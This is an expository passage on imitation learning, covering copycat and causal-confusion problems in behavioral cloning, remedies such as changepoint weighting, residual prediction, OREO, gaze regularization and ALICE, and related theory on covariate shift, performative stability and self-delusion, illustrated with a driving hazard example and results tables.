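An engineer can't easily make the images clearer, but can make the changepoints count for more:

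1. Train a small network to predict the expert's action from her past actions only.
2. Measure this network's error at every step of the demonstrations.
3. Give more weight to the steps where the error is large. For driving, Wen and colleagues multiplied the weight of the top 10% by five.
4. Train the policy on all the demonstrations with these weights.

The hazard example shows how much weight is enough. Let each step where the expert's action changes count $w$ times. The light is wrong on exactly these steps, so following it has a weighted error of $0.05w$. The camera is wrong on a tenth of the other steps and a tenth of these, which gives

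$$0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1 \times w = 0.095 + 0.005w.$$

Predicting from the camera gives the lower weighted error when $0.045w > 0.095$, or $w > 2.1$. Above that weight, the best predictor follows the camera whenever the two inputs disagree, even though this doubles its unweighted held-out error from 5% to 10%.

Much larger weights cause a new failure. The camera and the light are both right with probability $0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.855$ and both wrong with probability $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$. If $w$ exceeds 171, the second case outweighs the first, and the best predictor always does the opposite of its last action. In the driving experiments, too, a policy trained with very large weights on the changepoints sometimes failed to stay in its lane.

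Wen and colleagues tested the method in CARLA's dense traffic. Their data already included disturbed driving and side-camera views, two common ways of teaching recovery. Policies that used history received six earlier frames. All policies were tested both with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Policy | Success, speed given | Success, speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
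| Plain clone with history | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| History, target-conditioned adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| History, changepoints weighted | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| History, DAgger with 120,000 queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |

When the policy received the speed, adding history made the plain clone worse, and weighting only brought it back to the level of a policy without history. Wen and colleagues suggest that the benchmark's traffic rarely requires a driver to remember anything except its own speed. Without the speed input, history was essential, and weighting raised the success rate by 11 percentage points. The results also depend on which steps receive the extra weight. Boosting, a standard technique that gives more weight to whatever the policy gets wrong, produced success rates of only 3% and 10%.

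With the speed given, the weighted policy had a slightly higher held-out error than the plain clone overall but a lower one at the changepoints, as the hazard example would suggest. With the speed withheld, the weighted policy's unweighted error was lower everywhere, even on the training data (0.0167 against 0.0217), so the plain clone had not found the best fit to its own recordings. In this case, unlike in the hazard example, a better prediction than copying was available. Copying was probably a shortcut that training found early and did not leave.

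Weighting can amplify mistakes in the recordings. Past actions don't predict a mislabeled step well, so the method gives that step more weight. Wen and colleagues thought this problem possible but did not see it in their experiments.

### Residuals, leakage penalties, masked objects and gaze

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) splits the policy into two streams. A memory stream receives the whole history and learns to predict the residual $a_t - a_{t-1}$, the change in the expert's action. A policy stream receives only the current frame and the memory stream's internal features, and predicts the action. The policy stream's loss doesn't update the memory stream, so it can't train the memory stream to supply the previous action.

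In CARLA's dense traffic, without speed as an input, this design completed 52.0 episodes on average, compared with 34.1 for the plain clone with history and 41.9 for changepoint weighting. The memory stream alone completed none, because the change in an action is not enough to determine the action.

Chuang and colleagues also tested for copying more directly. They took moments when the car was moving and the policy's output was to keep driving, and replaced all the earlier frames with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to have been standing still. The plain clone switched to stopping in 40.88% of these cases, the weighted one in 22.96% and the two-stream policy in 16.18%. This is better evidence of copying than predictable actions are, because only the history was changed.

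Chuang and colleagues' design assumes that the current frame doesn't show the previous action, so a brake light on the dashboard would defeat it. The residual can also reveal the previous action, which it is supposed to hide. If the only actions are braking and not braking, a prediction that the driver is about to stop braking implies that she was braking. They acknowledge that their objective cannot guarantee the removal of all such information.

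In 2023, Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, returned to the adversary's aim and stated it as a condition. Given the expert's current action, the clone's action should be independent of the expert's previous one:

$$A^I_t \perp A^E_{t-1} \mid A^E_t,$$

where $I$ marks the imitator and $E$ the expert. A clone that always matched the expert would satisfy this, so the condition restricts only the mistakes a clone makes. In the hazard example, the light-following policy's mistakes always repeat the expert's previous action, while the camera's mistakes are unrelated to it.

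Seo and colleagues replaced the adversary with a penalty computed directly from each batch of examples, because training two networks against each other is unstable. The penalty uses kernels, functions that measure how similar two data points are, to estimate how strongly the embedding still depends on the previous action once the current action is known. On a scale where the expert scores 100, the penalty raised the score in a CARLA lane-driving task from 52.5 to 72.9, while the adversary reached 57.1.

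The other two methods work on parts of the image. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* proposes OREO, which first trains a network to assign each patch of an image one of 512 codes. Patches that show the same kind of object, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. While the policy trains, but not when it plays, OREO picks codes at random and hides every patch that has them, so that the policy can't depend on any single object.

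On the 27 Atari games where de Haan and colleagues' masks had scored below plain cloning, OREO raised the mean score from 73.2% to 105.6% of a human player's. Hiding random blocks without regard to objects reached 91.7%, so much of the gain did not depend on choosing which objects to hide. The same paper also reports a nuisance that nobody had added, the displayed score in Pong. A policy trained on ordinary images relied on the score and did badly when the experimenters covered it, but a policy trained with the score covered played well either way.

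OREO doesn't require prior knowledge of which object is the nuisance, but it doesn't identify that object either. In the hazard example, a network that can respond differently to each combination of hidden inputs would learn to use the camera when the light is hidden, but would still follow the light when driving with both inputs visible.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) added a record of where the expert looked to the training data. An eye tracker gives a gaze point for each frame, and the program turns the points from nearby frames into a map of blurred spots. Training also penalizes differences between this map and a map of where the policy's image network is most active. The policy needs no gaze data when it acts.

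On 15 Atari games with the previous action displayed, the gaze penalty improved on plain cloning by an average of 27.1%, compared with 11.3% for OREO. Combining the penalty with a method that uses gaze to decide which parts of the network's activity to drop raised the average improvement to 32.7%.

The theory behind the gaze penalty assumes that nuisance variables don't affect where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true, since people can be distracted. They also state that their method is not designed for the copycat problem over time. It can teach a policy to ignore a number in the corner of the screen, but when the previous action shows up as motion between frames, that motion may be on the objects the expert is watching.

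### Assumptions the recordings cannot check

All these methods depend on a guess about the nuisance. Four of them assume it is the previous action, OREO assumes it is an object its codes can isolate, and the gaze penalty assumes it is located where the expert doesn't look.

Ordinary recordings can't confirm the guess. A second driver might ignore hazards and brake on a whim, repeating her previous action except at the 5% of steps when she changes her mind. If a sensor that detects her current intention 90% of the time replaced the camera, her recordings would have exactly the same statistics as those in the hazard example. But her previous action does influence her next one, so her clone should copy it. Any method that uses only the recorded inputs and actions will give the same answer for both drivers and be wrong about one of them.

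More realistic drivers also sometimes need their previous action. A driver steering around a tree can pass it on either side, and while the tree is still straight ahead, only her last few movements show which side she has chosen. A residual of zero fits both choices, so the two-stream policy might not retain which one she made. The target-conditioned adversary should do better, because it keeps information that the previous and current steering angles share, and here the two are nearly the same.

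Later comparisons suggest that the guesses don't transfer reliably between tasks. Seo and colleagues compared residual prediction and changepoint weighting with plain cloning in nine settings, eight with simulated robots and one with driving. Residual prediction scored below plain cloning in all nine, and changepoint weighting did so in seven. Both methods had improved on plain cloning in their own papers' tests. The result for weighting needs some caution, because Seo and colleagues describe keyframes as the steps that past actions predict well, the opposite of the original definition. If their code follows that description, they tested a different method.

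Recordings also don't determine how strong the correction should be. When Seo and colleagues increased their penalty on Walker2d, the leakage kept falling, but the score did not keep rising. They chose the strength that scored best in rollouts, and Wen and colleagues chose their weights the same way. The policies trained on recordings alone, but the experimenters tuned them by letting them act. Held-out error can't replace those rollouts because it often favors a clone that copies past actions.

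Seo and colleagues say that choosing the strength from recordings alone is an open problem. OREO partly avoids this problem by using the same default settings in all 27 games. All of these tests took place in simulators or video games. On a real car, tuning the strength with rollouts would require the risky trial runs that training on recordings was meant to avoid.

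## Is it a causal problem or covariate shift?

Most of the engineers who tried to stop clones from copying accepted the 2019 diagnosis that a clone fails because it mistakes correlates of the expert's actions for causes. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues rejected this diagnosis in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021). They agreed that a cloned car may start braking and never stop, but attributed this to ordinary covariate shift, made worse because the policy's actions feed back into its inputs. If the problem is causal, an engineer should find out which inputs the expert responds to, whereas more data, a larger network or a reweighting of the recordings may be enough to fix covariate shift.

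### The objection: nothing is hidden

De Haan and colleagues had named the previous state and action as the confounder that links the brake light to the braking. Spencer and colleagues reply that the learner in those experiments observes all the variables, so nothing is confounded. They use a textbook criterion, by which inputs $x$ and an action $a$ are unconfounded if

$$p(a \mid do(x)) = p(a \mid x).$$

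The dashboard example meets this criterion if $x$ stands for the pedestrian and the light together. The driver brakes for the pedestrian whatever the light shows, so it makes no difference whether someone sets the two inputs or observes them. The criterion fails for the light alone, as the example of the mechanic's rewired light showed. Both statements about confounding are correct, because de Haan and colleagues were describing single inputs and Spencer and colleagues were describing the whole set, which is what a clone learns from.

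Spencer and colleagues conclude that cloning will recover the expert's policy under three conditions:

- The recordings are unlimited.
- They have full support, meaning that every combination of inputs appears in them.
- The expert is realizable with the learner's inputs and policy class.

On one view, a clone fails because it has too little data or too restricted a policy class. Either one leaves the clone with some errors, and the feedback from its actions to its later inputs determines how much harm they do. A clone tends to rely on inputs that predict the expert's action very well in the recordings but are related to it differently once the clone is driving.

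They concede one case. If a confounder is hidden from the learner, they agree that the clone will perform badly even with unlimited data.

### Three regimes

The quadratic bound $T^2\varepsilon$ describes the worst case, yet engineers have often cloned drivers successfully. Spencer and colleagues explain the difference by sorting imitation problems into three regimes. As before, a run has $T$ steps, $\varepsilon$ is the clone's error rate on the expert's states, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost $J$. The new quantity is $C$, a limit on how much more often the learner visits any state than the expert does:

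$$\frac{d^{\pi}(x)}{d^{\pi_E}(x)} \le C \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

A finite $C$ means that the demonstrations cover every state the learner will reach, if only thinly.

| Regime | Expert realizable | $C$ finite | Extra cost of plain cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | not required | none, once $\varepsilon = 0$ | more data and a broad policy class |
| Goldilocks | no | yes | at most $\min(TCu\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$ | reweighting, with a simulator |
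| Hard | no | no | up to $T^2\varepsilon$ | expert queries, as in DAgger |

In the easy regime, a clone that makes no errors on the expert's states stays in those states, so it drives exactly as the expert does, even if it relies on the brake light.

In the Goldilocks regime, no state is more than $C$ times as common under the learner as under the expert, so the learner's error rate on its own states is at most $C\varepsilon$. Each error adds at most $u$ to the total cost, so over $T$ steps the errors add at most $TCu\varepsilon$. The older bound $T^2\varepsilon$ still applies if it is smaller.

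In the hard regime, the learner can reach states that the expert never visits, so training requires asking the expert what to do in them. Even that can't rule out quadratic growth in error if wrong actions are irreversible.

### ALICE: reweighting the demonstrations

Spencer and colleagues guess that many real problems belong to the Goldilocks regime. For these they propose ALICE, short for Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts, which applies the usual remedy for covariate shift and gives more weight to the demonstrations that resemble what the learner will meet. In its simplest version the loss at step $t$ is

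$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim \text{demonstrations}}\left[\frac{d^{\hat\pi}_t(x)}{d^{\pi_E}_t(x)}\;\ell(\pi(x), a)\right],$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that is driving. The learner needs a simulator but no further answers from the expert:

1. It runs its latest policy in the simulator and records the states.
2. It estimates how much more common each demonstrated state has become, and weights the demonstrations accordingly.
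3. It adds these weighted losses to those of earlier rounds and trains a new policy on all of them.
4. It repeats the procedure and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

If the weighted loss is at most $\varepsilon$ and the error in estimating the ratio is at most $\gamma$, then

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi_E) + Tu(\varepsilon + \gamma).$$

The cost grows in proportion to $T$, as with DAgger, without the factor $C$. But the ratio is hard to estimate. Spencer and colleagues suggest raising it to a power between 0 and 1 to limit extreme values, which also weakens the correction. Another version of ALICE avoids the ratio and matches the states that follow the learner's actions to the expert's next states. This version requires that the learner can always return to the expert's distribution in one step, which Spencer and colleagues acknowledge is often a very strong requirement.

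### The reruns

Spencer and colleagues reported no results for ALICE on the standard control tasks because they found that plain cloning already did nearly as well as the expert. They trained each clone on 25 expert runs and averaged the rewards over seven random seeds.

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone with previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −71.7 | −78.4 | −80.0 |
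| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| Reacher | −4.4 | −4.9 | −4.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 4515 | 4388 | 4338 |
| Ant | 4186 | 3353 | 2919 |
| Walker2d | 5496 | 5349 | 4451 |
| Hopper | 3554 | 3258 | not reported |

They say they repeated experiments in which earlier authors, including de Haan and colleagues, had found cloning weak, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks. Their networks for the simulated robots had two hidden layers of 512 units and trained for 20 million steps.

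The Hopper clone earned a reward of 3258 against the expert's 3554, which is good evidence that Hopper is an easy task for a well-trained clone. But this clone did not receive the previous action as an input, and adding that input lowered the reward in 2019, so the result is not evidence about causal confusion.

The last column does test this. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had found a gap, the previous action did no harm. The 25 runs there amount to about 2,500 samples, well above the 300 in the default experiment in de Haan and colleagues' code. Scores fell by about 900 points in Walker2d and about 430 in Ant, but the runs varied a lot. If the published spreads are standard deviations across the seven seeds, the drop is about 1.5 standard errors in Walker2d and less than 0.5 in Ant. With so few runs, neither result is strong evidence either way.

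Spencer and colleagues also cite Wen and colleagues' copycat experiments, in which a cloned policy with an information bottleneck and no adversary performed almost as well as DAgger on many tasks. But in Hopper, it earned less than half of DAgger's reward.

### The causal reply

Defenders of the causal account can answer that consistency with unlimited data is weak evidence about the clones people actually train. When data is short, many policies fit the recordings about equally well, and the causal graph helps predict which of them will fail. In Pong, for example, adding the previous action lowered the held-out loss but turned a winning player into a losing one. A shortage of data explains why both clones made errors, but it doesn't by itself explain why the one with the lower loss played worse.

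The Pong result also shows that the clone without the previous action was not in the easy regime. If the screen had determined the expert's choices and this clone had learned the rule perfectly, adding the previous action could not have improved its predictions. It did improve them, so the clone must have been short of data, training or capacity, or the two frames lacked something the expert used. Spencer and colleagues claim this, but it also means their conditions can fail in a simple video game with up to 800,000 samples. They are less likely to hold for a human driver and a dashboard camera.

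Both accounts describe the same mechanism. Spencer and colleagues accept that the clone relies on inputs that predict well only while the expert is driving, and de Haan and colleagues had attributed the problem to distributional shift. But de Haan and colleagues consider an input safe if it causes the expert's action, whereas Spencer and colleagues require it to remain informative when the learner drives.

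### The hazard example with two cameras

The hazard example, where the light shows the driver's previous action, can test both accounts. Suppose first that the camera is always right. Following the camera then always matches the expert, while following the light is wrong at the 5% of steps where the hazard has just switched. The camera gives a lower cloning loss once the recordings contain switches in both directions, and a stretch of 100 steps has a 96% chance of containing both. A stretch of 20 steps has a 36% chance of containing no switch at all. In that case the camera and the light agree throughout, so the recordings give no basis for choosing between them. The clone's mistake would be exactly the one de Haan and colleagues describe, and more data would fix it, as Spencer and colleagues say.

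With the original 90% camera, more data doesn't help. The recordings have full support because they include every combination of camera and light, but no rule based on these two inputs can reproduce the expert. Following the light is still the best prediction, and the resulting policy freezes. Spencer and colleagues concede this case because the hazard is a confounder that the learner can't observe directly. The inputs fail Spencer and colleagues' own criterion, since the expert brakes 68% of the time when the camera reads "clear" and the light is on, but would brake 50% of the time if someone set both inputs to those values.

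Their bound still describes the failure accurately. In the full state, which includes the hazard, the light is wrong at 5% of the expert's steps and, in the long run, at 50% of the steps of the policy that follows the light, so $C = 10$. If the cost is the number of steps on which the policy differs from the expert, one wrong action adds 1 to it, so $u = 1$.

| Policy | $\varepsilon$ | $C$ | Bound $TCu\varepsilon$ for 100 steps | Actual wrong steps |
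|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-following | 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 45.5 |
| Camera-only | 0.10 | 2.8 | 28 | 10 |

The light-following policy makes half as many errors on the recordings as the camera-only policy, but all of them occur in states that become ten times as common when it drives. The camera-only policy's errors are spread evenly over all the states, so a change in how often each state occurs doesn't affect its error rate.

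Whether ALICE helps depends on which variables its weights use. If the weights depend only on the camera and the light, they change how much each combination of inputs counts, but not the best action for that combination. For example, every recorded step with a "clear" reading and a lit light gets the same weight. The expert is therefore braking in 68% of those steps both before and after weighting, so the best policy is still to follow the light.

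The weights must also depend on the hazard. Its state is available in the simulator, and the expert's braking reveals it in the recordings. Steps where the hazard has just switched then count ten times as much as before and all other steps about half as much, a weight ratio of 19 to 1. This is changepoint weighting with a weight of 19, well within the range of 2.1 to 171 in which that method works here. The camera is right 90% of the time on the weighted recordings and the light 50%, so the retrained policy follows the camera.

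### Why the usual categories of shift fit badly

When the learner takes over from the expert, only the rule for choosing actions changes. The hazard still switches at 5% of steps, the camera still errs at 10%, the light is wired the same way, and the expert would still brake for the same hazards. The shift is therefore covariate shift in the full state (the hazard, the camera reading and the light). The states occur with different frequencies, but the right action in each state stays the same.

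The learner doesn't see the full state, and in its own inputs the relation between the light and the right action changes with the driver. So does what the expert would probably do when the camera and the light disagree:

| Driver | Light is right | Expert would brake if camera reads "clear" and light is on |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 95% | 68% |
| Camera-only policy | 86% | 41% |
| Light-following policy, in the long run | 50% | 10% |

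The last column is $p(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the learner's input and $y$ is what the expert would do. Covariate shift requires this probability to stay the same, but it falls from 68% to 10%, so by the standard definition this is concept shift.

Concept shift is also an awkward description, because the expert's rule is fixed and anyone who knows how the light works can calculate the change from the new driver's policy. Label shift doesn't fit, because the hazard is on half the time no matter who is driving, so the label frequencies don't change.

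All the standard categories also assume a test distribution that exists before anyone chooses a model. A policy's error when it drives is

$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d^{\pi}}\big[\ell(\pi(x), \pi_E(x))\big],$$

where $x$ is the full state and each policy uses the part of it that it observes. The policy $\pi$ appears twice, in the loss and in the distribution. Two policies face two different tests, and neither test exists until someone has chosen the policy. The weights $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ used to correct covariate shift need samples from $p_T$, which here means rollouts or a simulator good enough to replace them. Spencer and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg problem, and it is why ALICE has to alternate between driving and training.

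### Stable points

Researchers in other fields had been working on the same difficulty. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky, which makes the applicant more likely to default. The paper writes $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The deployed model is the only source of shift in this framework, unlike in the general problem of data that drifts over time.

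Perdomo and colleagues describe $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, in causal terms, as the distribution that follows an intervention setting the model's parameters to $\theta$. This description suits imitation learning well, because changing the driver is an intervention on the policy that leaves every other mechanism unchanged. De Haan and colleagues had modeled the shift as an intervention on the inputs themselves. That is far more drastic, because setting the camera reading from outside would break its link to the hazard, which a new driver leaves intact.

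A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its own use:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(Z; \theta)\big].$$

Here $Z$ is an input together with its outcome. Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) lets the distribution depend on the model's prediction function instead of its parameters. This is more natural for a policy, because two networks with different weights visit the same states if they always choose the same actions.

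To apply the definition to imitation, let $Z$ be the learner's inputs together with what the expert would do at that moment. The light-following policy fits the expert's data best, but not the data it generates by driving. When it drives for 100 steps, the light predicts the expert's action correctly about 55% of the time and the camera 90%, so retraining on this data produces the camera-only policy. When the camera-only policy drives, the light is correct 86% of the time and the camera still 90%. Retraining then gives the camera-only policy again, so that policy is stable.

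The camera-only policy would be stable with any camera that is right more than half the time. When this policy drives, the light shows the camera's reading from one step ago, which is less reliable than the current one. The light-following policy could also be stable, but only in very short runs. When a run starts from a correct action and lasts at most three steps, the light is right more than 90% of the time on average.

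Perdomo and colleagues use the name "repeated risk minimization" for this cycle of deploying and retraining, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as the foundational method for reaching a stable point. In the hazard example, it reaches the camera-only policy after one round of retraining. It resembles DAgger without the accumulated data, and it also needs to query an expert about what to do in the learner's states. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and if small changes in the parameters cause sufficiently small changes in the data. If any of these conditions fails, it may never converge. A cloned driver can easily violate the last condition, since a slight change in a network's weights may determine whether the car stops.

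A stable model also doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature $X$ is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \kappa\theta X$, where $\kappa$ measures how much the prediction influences the coin. With squared error, the stable parameter is $\mu/(1-\kappa)$ and the one with the lowest error is $\mu/(1-2\kappa)$. For $\mu = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, these are 0.22 and 0.25. The model with $\theta = 0.25$ is overconfident, but its confidence makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict.

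### Shift as a way to score better

The coin shows that a learner may do better by changing its data than by predicting it more accurately. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined when learning algorithms exploit this. They call a shift auto-induced when an algorithm causes it through its own behavior. A crash predictor trained in summer gets data from a different distribution when it snows, but that shift would happen without the predictor. If the predictor warns drivers and they avoid crashes, it has caused a shift itself. That shift is welcome, and Krueger and colleagues stress that auto-induced shifts are not bad in themselves.

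Policy-induced shift is an example of auto-induced shift. In a study of recommendation systems, Krueger and colleagues show that auto-induced shift can take either standard form. Inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away, which changes the mix of inputs, or change what a given reader wants, which changes the relation between inputs and labels.

In one small experiment, algorithms had to predict two random numbers, and the right answer was always zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one number reduced the variance of the other at the next step, and so reduced future errors. Algorithms trained with ordinary gradient descent did not learn to do this. Those trained with population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst of several learners with copies of the best, often did.

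Behavioral cloning resembles the gradient-descent case. The clone's loss depends only on states the expert visited, so changing what the clone will see later cannot lower it. The frozen car is therefore a side effect of training. But if engineers select policies by how they perform in rollouts, the selection may favor policies that improve their results by changing their own inputs. Spencer and colleagues recommend that benchmarks measure how often a policy disagrees with the expert in the states the policy itself reaches. A car that drove into a ditch would show no further disagreement on that measure, because even the expert could only sit still there.

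### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

Feedback doesn't always make errors compound, and later theory gives a better idea of when it does. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that plain cloning can avoid the quadratic cost without any expert queries. They assume a deterministic, realizable expert and a clone trained with the log loss, the usual negative log-likelihood. Let $n$ be the number of recorded runs, $R$ the largest possible total cost of a run, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the learner's class. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

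$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi_E) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

If each step costs at most 1, then $R$ is at most $T$, and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run.

The proof counts errors per run instead of per step. Let $p$ be the probability that the clone disagrees with the expert at least once in a run. If they never disagree, their runs are identical, so the extra cost is at most $Rp$. The value of $p$ is the same whether the clone or the expert is acting, because the two runs are identical until the first disagreement. The older argument bounded the error rate per step, $\varepsilon$, and allowed $p$ to be as large as $T\varepsilon$, which introduced the second factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues show that training with the log loss controls $p$ directly.

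With a perfect camera, the hazard example meets the theorem's conditions. Two on-off inputs allow 16 deterministic rules for braking. Given 1,000 recorded runs of 100 steps each, the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the clone makes at most about five extra errors per run. This guarantee is very loose, since a single run is usually enough to find the right rule. With the 90% camera, none of the 16 rules reproduces the expert, so the guarantee no longer applies.

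The linear growth also requires the clone to use the same policy, or at least shared parameters, at every step. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, so the growth becomes quadratic again and DAgger can do better than cloning. For shared policies, Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on growth proportional to $T/n$ in general, even with expert queries. When they tested cloning on Walker2d and the Atari game BeamRider, the gap to the expert, relative to the total reward, did not widen in longer runs. They still list what de Haan and colleagues found among the instabilities that probably occur in practice, and say that existing theory's assumptions are often too coarse to explain them.

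Steering angles and motor torques raise a further problem, because a clone almost never matches a continuous action exactly. By the measure that Foster and colleagues use, it disagrees with the expert at nearly every step, however small the differences are. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that these small differences can grow exponentially. The expert in their theorem is smooth and deterministic, and the learner observes the full state. The system is also stable, both by itself and under the expert's control, meaning that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast. Even so, for any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, there are problems in which the extra cost is at least

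$$c\,\min\!\left(1.05^{T}\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon_n$ is the error on the expert's states that a good learner can achieve with $n$ demonstrations. $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be, and $c$ is a constant. When $T = 100$ steps, $1.05^T$ is about 130.

The proof uses two possible worlds that the learner can't tell apart from the demonstrations. The expert for each world keeps that world stable but would destabilize the other. A policy that did nothing would be safe in both but would imitate either expert poorly. If the learner imitates well, it destabilizes one of the two worlds, and its small errors there grow at every step.

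This is a deliberately constructed worst case, but it matters for the dispute because it contains no nuisance correlate and no hidden variable. Feedback alone can make a clone fail even when the clone has correctly identified everything the expert responds to, so finding the true causes can't be a complete remedy.

Simchowitz and colleagues' theorem does not cover policies that commit to several actions at a time, or whose randomness depends on the state. In their simulations of the system they constructed, a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers, drifted less than a clone trained with squared error. Executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the drift further.

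Randomness that depends on the input also helps in the hazard example. The light-following policy freezes because it always takes the action it rates as more likely. If it instead samples its action from the probabilities it has learned, it follows the camera in 32% of the cases where the camera and the light disagree. It then matches the expert on 93% of the recorded steps and, in the long run, on 82% of the steps when it drives. A camera-only policy that samples in the same way scores 82% in both cases. The light therefore still raises the clone's score on recordings, but it no longer makes the driving worse.

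Better recordings can also limit compounding errors. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning keeps these errors limited if the expert's policy is smooth and keeps the system stable, and if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path. Pomerleau used shifted camera images for the same purpose in 1990. If the system is unstable and the demonstrations are not spread out, exponential error growth can be unavoidable for any method that learns from recordings alone.

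## When the expert knows something the learner cannot see

In the hazard example with the 90% camera, more recordings don't help because the expert knows whether there is a hazard and the learner doesn't. Giving the learner a memory can make things worse. In the recordings, past actions are good evidence of what the expert knew, but in a rollout they reflect only the learner's own guesses. A policy fitted to the recordings still uses its own past actions as if the expert had chosen them.

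### Two doors, one prize

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and explains it with a puzzle about two boxes, retold here with doors. A prize is behind one door and a frog is behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that door. An engineer fits a probabilistic model to many recordings of which door she opened and what was behind it.

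Let $\theta$ be the door with the prize and $a$ the door that someone opens. If the expert opens door 1, an observer can apply Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1\mid\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1\mid\theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times 0.5}{1\times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5} = 1.$$

This is correct, since she would not have opened door 1 otherwise.

Now suppose the model chooses the door. It has no access to $\theta$, and the expert opened each door half the time, so it picks at random. If it then updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, the same calculation gives a prize probability of 1 whichever door it picked, although the real probability is 50%.

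The learner's choice did not depend on $\theta$, so the correct update treats it as an intervention. This removes the arrow from $\theta$ to $a$, and with it the factor $P(a \mid \theta)$:

$$P(\theta=1 \mid do(a=1)) = P(\theta=1) = 0.5.$$

Once the learner also sees an outcome $o$, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a), \qquad P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

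Both use the outcome, but only the first also counts the choice of action as evidence. Ortega and colleagues add that the correct update depends on the causal graph. For example, if someone put the prize behind whichever door the learner opened, opening door 1 would mean the prize was there.

More recordings of this expert can't help, because she never opens the door with the frog. Suppose each run allows two attempts and the prize stays where it is. The rules "open the same door again" and "open the same door again unless it had the frog" both fit every recording. A learner finds the prize on its second attempt half the time with the first rule and always with the second. Asking the expert once what to do after the learner has found the frog would show which rule is right.

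### When failure looks like success

Self-delusion can persist even when the expert sometimes errs and the recordings therefore include failures. Ortega and colleagues show this with a five-armed bandit, a game in which the player repeatedly pulls one of five levers, called arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each other arm with probability 0.1.

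A learner that doesn't know the best arm starts with a 20% probability for each. After pulling arm 3 once, its probability that arm 3 is best should be:

| How the learner treats its own pull | After a payout | After no payout |
|---|---|---|
| As an observation | 82% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 43% | 8% |

With the wrong update, the learner becomes more confident that arm 3 is the best even when the arm pays nothing. The missing payout is 3 to 1 evidence against arm 3, but the update also counts the pull as 6 to 1 evidence for it, because the expert would have been six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best.

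Ortega and colleagues ran each kind of learner three times for 20 rounds. Of the three learners that treated their pulls as observations, two settled mainly on a wrong arm, and one kept pulling an arm that had paid only a few times. In the last five rounds, the three together pulled the best arm 5 times out of 15, compared with 14 out of 15 for the learners that treated their pulls as interventions.

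*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tested the same game more thoroughly, varying how often the expert erred and how often the feedback was false, and averaging results over 100 trials of 2,000 steps. Learners that treated their actions as interventions matched the expert at every setting where the feedback was informative. The other learners matched her at some settings and failed at others, and a slight change in either error rate could change the result. In one failed case, the learner picked an arm at random and repeated it to the end, which gives a success rate of one in five.

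The sharp boundary follows from the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a learner already favors a wrong arm, so it pulls that arm with probability $p = 0.6$ and the best arm with probability $q = 0.1$. Let $e$ be the share of feedback that is false. On average, its own choices push its belief (in log-odds) further toward the wrong arm by $(p-q)\ln(p/q)$ per round, while the feedback pushes it back by

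$$(p+q)(1-2e)\ln\frac{1-e}{e}.$$

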